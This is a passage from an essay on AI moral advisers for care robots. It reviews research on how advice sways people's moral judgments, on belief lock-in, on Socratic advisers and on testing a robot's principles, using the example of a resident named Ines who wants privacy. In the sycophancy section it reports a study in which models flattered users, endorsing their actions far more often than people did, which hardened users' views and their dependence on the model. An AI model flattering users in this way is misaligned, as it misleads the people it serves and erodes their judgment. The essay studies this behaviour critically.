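Separating the two roles also eases Kenward and Sinclair's dilemma. A machine could act on widely shared values while arguing for better ones. It could then point out the faults of the consensus without forcing an engineer's values on anyone.

This works only if people think about the proposals, and there is some evidence that they may not. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment about sacrificing one person to save five. Participants received advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor, and it influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument. If carers treat a robot's proposals in the same way, the robot is in effect making the decisions. But this was a hypothetical dilemma with no obvious answer, and people may think harder about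 someone they look after every day.

### Does AI advice entrench moral views?

Advice could entrench people's moral views by confirming what they already think, or narrow the range of views by drawing everyone towards the same ones. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found evidence of the first effect. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more, much as Kenward and Sinclair would have predicted. However, the experiments were about people's own quarrels, and someone can become surer they were right in a quarrel without changing any general principle.

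The evidence for narrowing is less direct. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues describe a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from the results. In real conversations with GPT models, they found lasting drops in diversity after the release of new versions. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or tasks, and less varied conversations need not mean less varied moral views. To test Kenward and Sinclair's prediction properly, researchers would have to follow the moral views of people with and without AI advisers for years.

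### Questions instead of orders

How an adviser presents a proposal may affect whether people think about it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration. If a friend tells you it is raining and you believe him, you defer to him. If he points at the window and you look, he has inspired you to find out for yourself. An "authority machine" would tell a carer to leave the bathroom, while an "inspiration machine" might ask her how she would feel if somebody watched her bathe.

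Landes and colleagues favour inspiration because it can improve people's understanding and motivation. A carer who understands why Ines wants to be alone can respond sensibly when another resident objects to a microphone, even if the adviser has broken down. They also cite the view that people owe it to their community to do some moral thinking of their own. They are therefore unimpressed by advisers that only apply values the user entered at the start, because these give the user no reason to question those values. They prefer a "Socratic" adviser that asks questions.

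Inspiration also requires less of its source. In one example, a biologist called Sonja hears a colleague's standing joke that she has messed up her statistics, thinks back to her draft and realises that she has made a mistake. The colleague did not know about the mistake. A machine without moral understanding could prompt someone in the same way.

The form of a sentence does not guarantee any of this, since, as Landes and colleagues point out, "are you sure you want to order steak?" can be an order in disguise. Users also have to take an inspiration machine seriously enough to think about its questions, but not so seriously that they guess the expected answer and give it. Landes and colleagues are mainly concerned with making people morally better, but Ines may care more about whether the carer leaves than about why, and if she has fallen, a plain instruction to call an ambulance is better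 than a Socratic question.

### Checking a proposed principle

The carers cannot use a score to determine whether to adopt the robot's principle. LaCroix and Luccioni argued in 2025 that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. There are still several ways to find faults in a particular principle.

Carers could trace a proposed principle to the cases it came from. If those cases were all from a nursing home where a nurse was always within earshot, the principle might be too risky for a woman who lives alone. Tracing is easy for MedEthEx, but a language model cannot list the sentences that shaped its proposal, and the sources it names may not have influenced it. Even a complete list of cases would not show whether people had judged them correctly.

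Next, the carers could look for counterexamples, such as cases where Ines is drunk or her nephew has told her to send the robot away. A language model can quickly write hundreds of these, but it would be risky to let another model judge them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers kept the moral conflict the same but changed how the story was told and how the model had to answer. The verdicts of four models were fairly stable under superficial changes but highly sensitive to changes in point of view. A model might therefore accept a counterexample when Ines tells the story but reject it when her nephew does. Human judges can be wrong too. A slaveholder would have considered the conclusion that he should free his slaves a counterexample to the principle that people are equal.

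A principle can survive this search and still have rivals that fit the same cases equally well. One rival here is "leave when a competent person who is undressed asks not to be watched, unless she is in immediate danger". To separate the two, the carers need a case where the principles require different actions, such as Ines sitting fully dressed in her kitchen and wanting to phone her sister in private. The original principle requires the robot to leave, while the rival does not. If each such case eliminated half the remaining candidates, ten judgments would reduce 1,024 principles to one. Real cases rarely divide the candidates so evenly, and the method cannot find a principle that nobody put on the list. People also tend to disagree about the cases that separate rivals, as with the co-pilot who refused to fly.

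Finally, the people who would live with the principle can accept or reject it. On Richardson's account, only the moral community can make a new norm binding on everyone. Residents may raise objections that no test case contained. Ines, for example, might say she minds the microphone at the door more than the camera. But people sometimes accept bad principles, and sometimes reject good ones, as many did when strangers first offered to donate kidneys. Their agreement is also weaker evidence if the same machine has been advising them all along. It would help if they judged the difficult cases before seeing the principle or the machine's arguments for it.

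### Written rules and learned judgment

Since bad principles can pass all of these checks, designers also need to be able to find and remove them later. Explicit rules make this easier. A manager who thinks "immediate danger" is too narrow can change the phrase and work out which stored cases now get a different verdict. Readable rules can still hide problems, as GenEth's driving principle did when it ranked each of two actions above the other.

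A language model may have no rule to edit. Developers can train it on corrected examples, but this may also change its verdicts on cases they did not have in mind, so they have to test it again. The advantage is that the model can detect that Ines wants privacy even if nobody has added privacy to a list of features.

Some developers combine written principles with learned judgment. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping people build weapons that could cause mass casualties. For most other decisions, it explains what matters and why, and relies on the model to weigh the considerations. It has no rule about bathrooms, so a model that followed it would have to weigh Ines's wish to be left alone against her safety, much as a nurse would.

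Anyone can read and criticise this document, which is an advantage over principles hidden in parameters. But the text describes how the developer wants the model to behave, and training may not fully achieve that. To find out what the model would do for Ines, someone would have to test it on her case, preferably told once from her point of view and once from the nurse's.

The constitution also allows the model to reach novel and controversial conclusions when it thinks about ethics, but asks it to keep a very strong default of behaving in conventional, expected ways. If a conclusion seriously conflicts with basic values that most people share, the model should take this as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This is a sensible precaution against a clever argument for something terrible, but it could also lead a model to distrust a conclusion as unfamiliar as Gregory of Nyssa's was in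 379.
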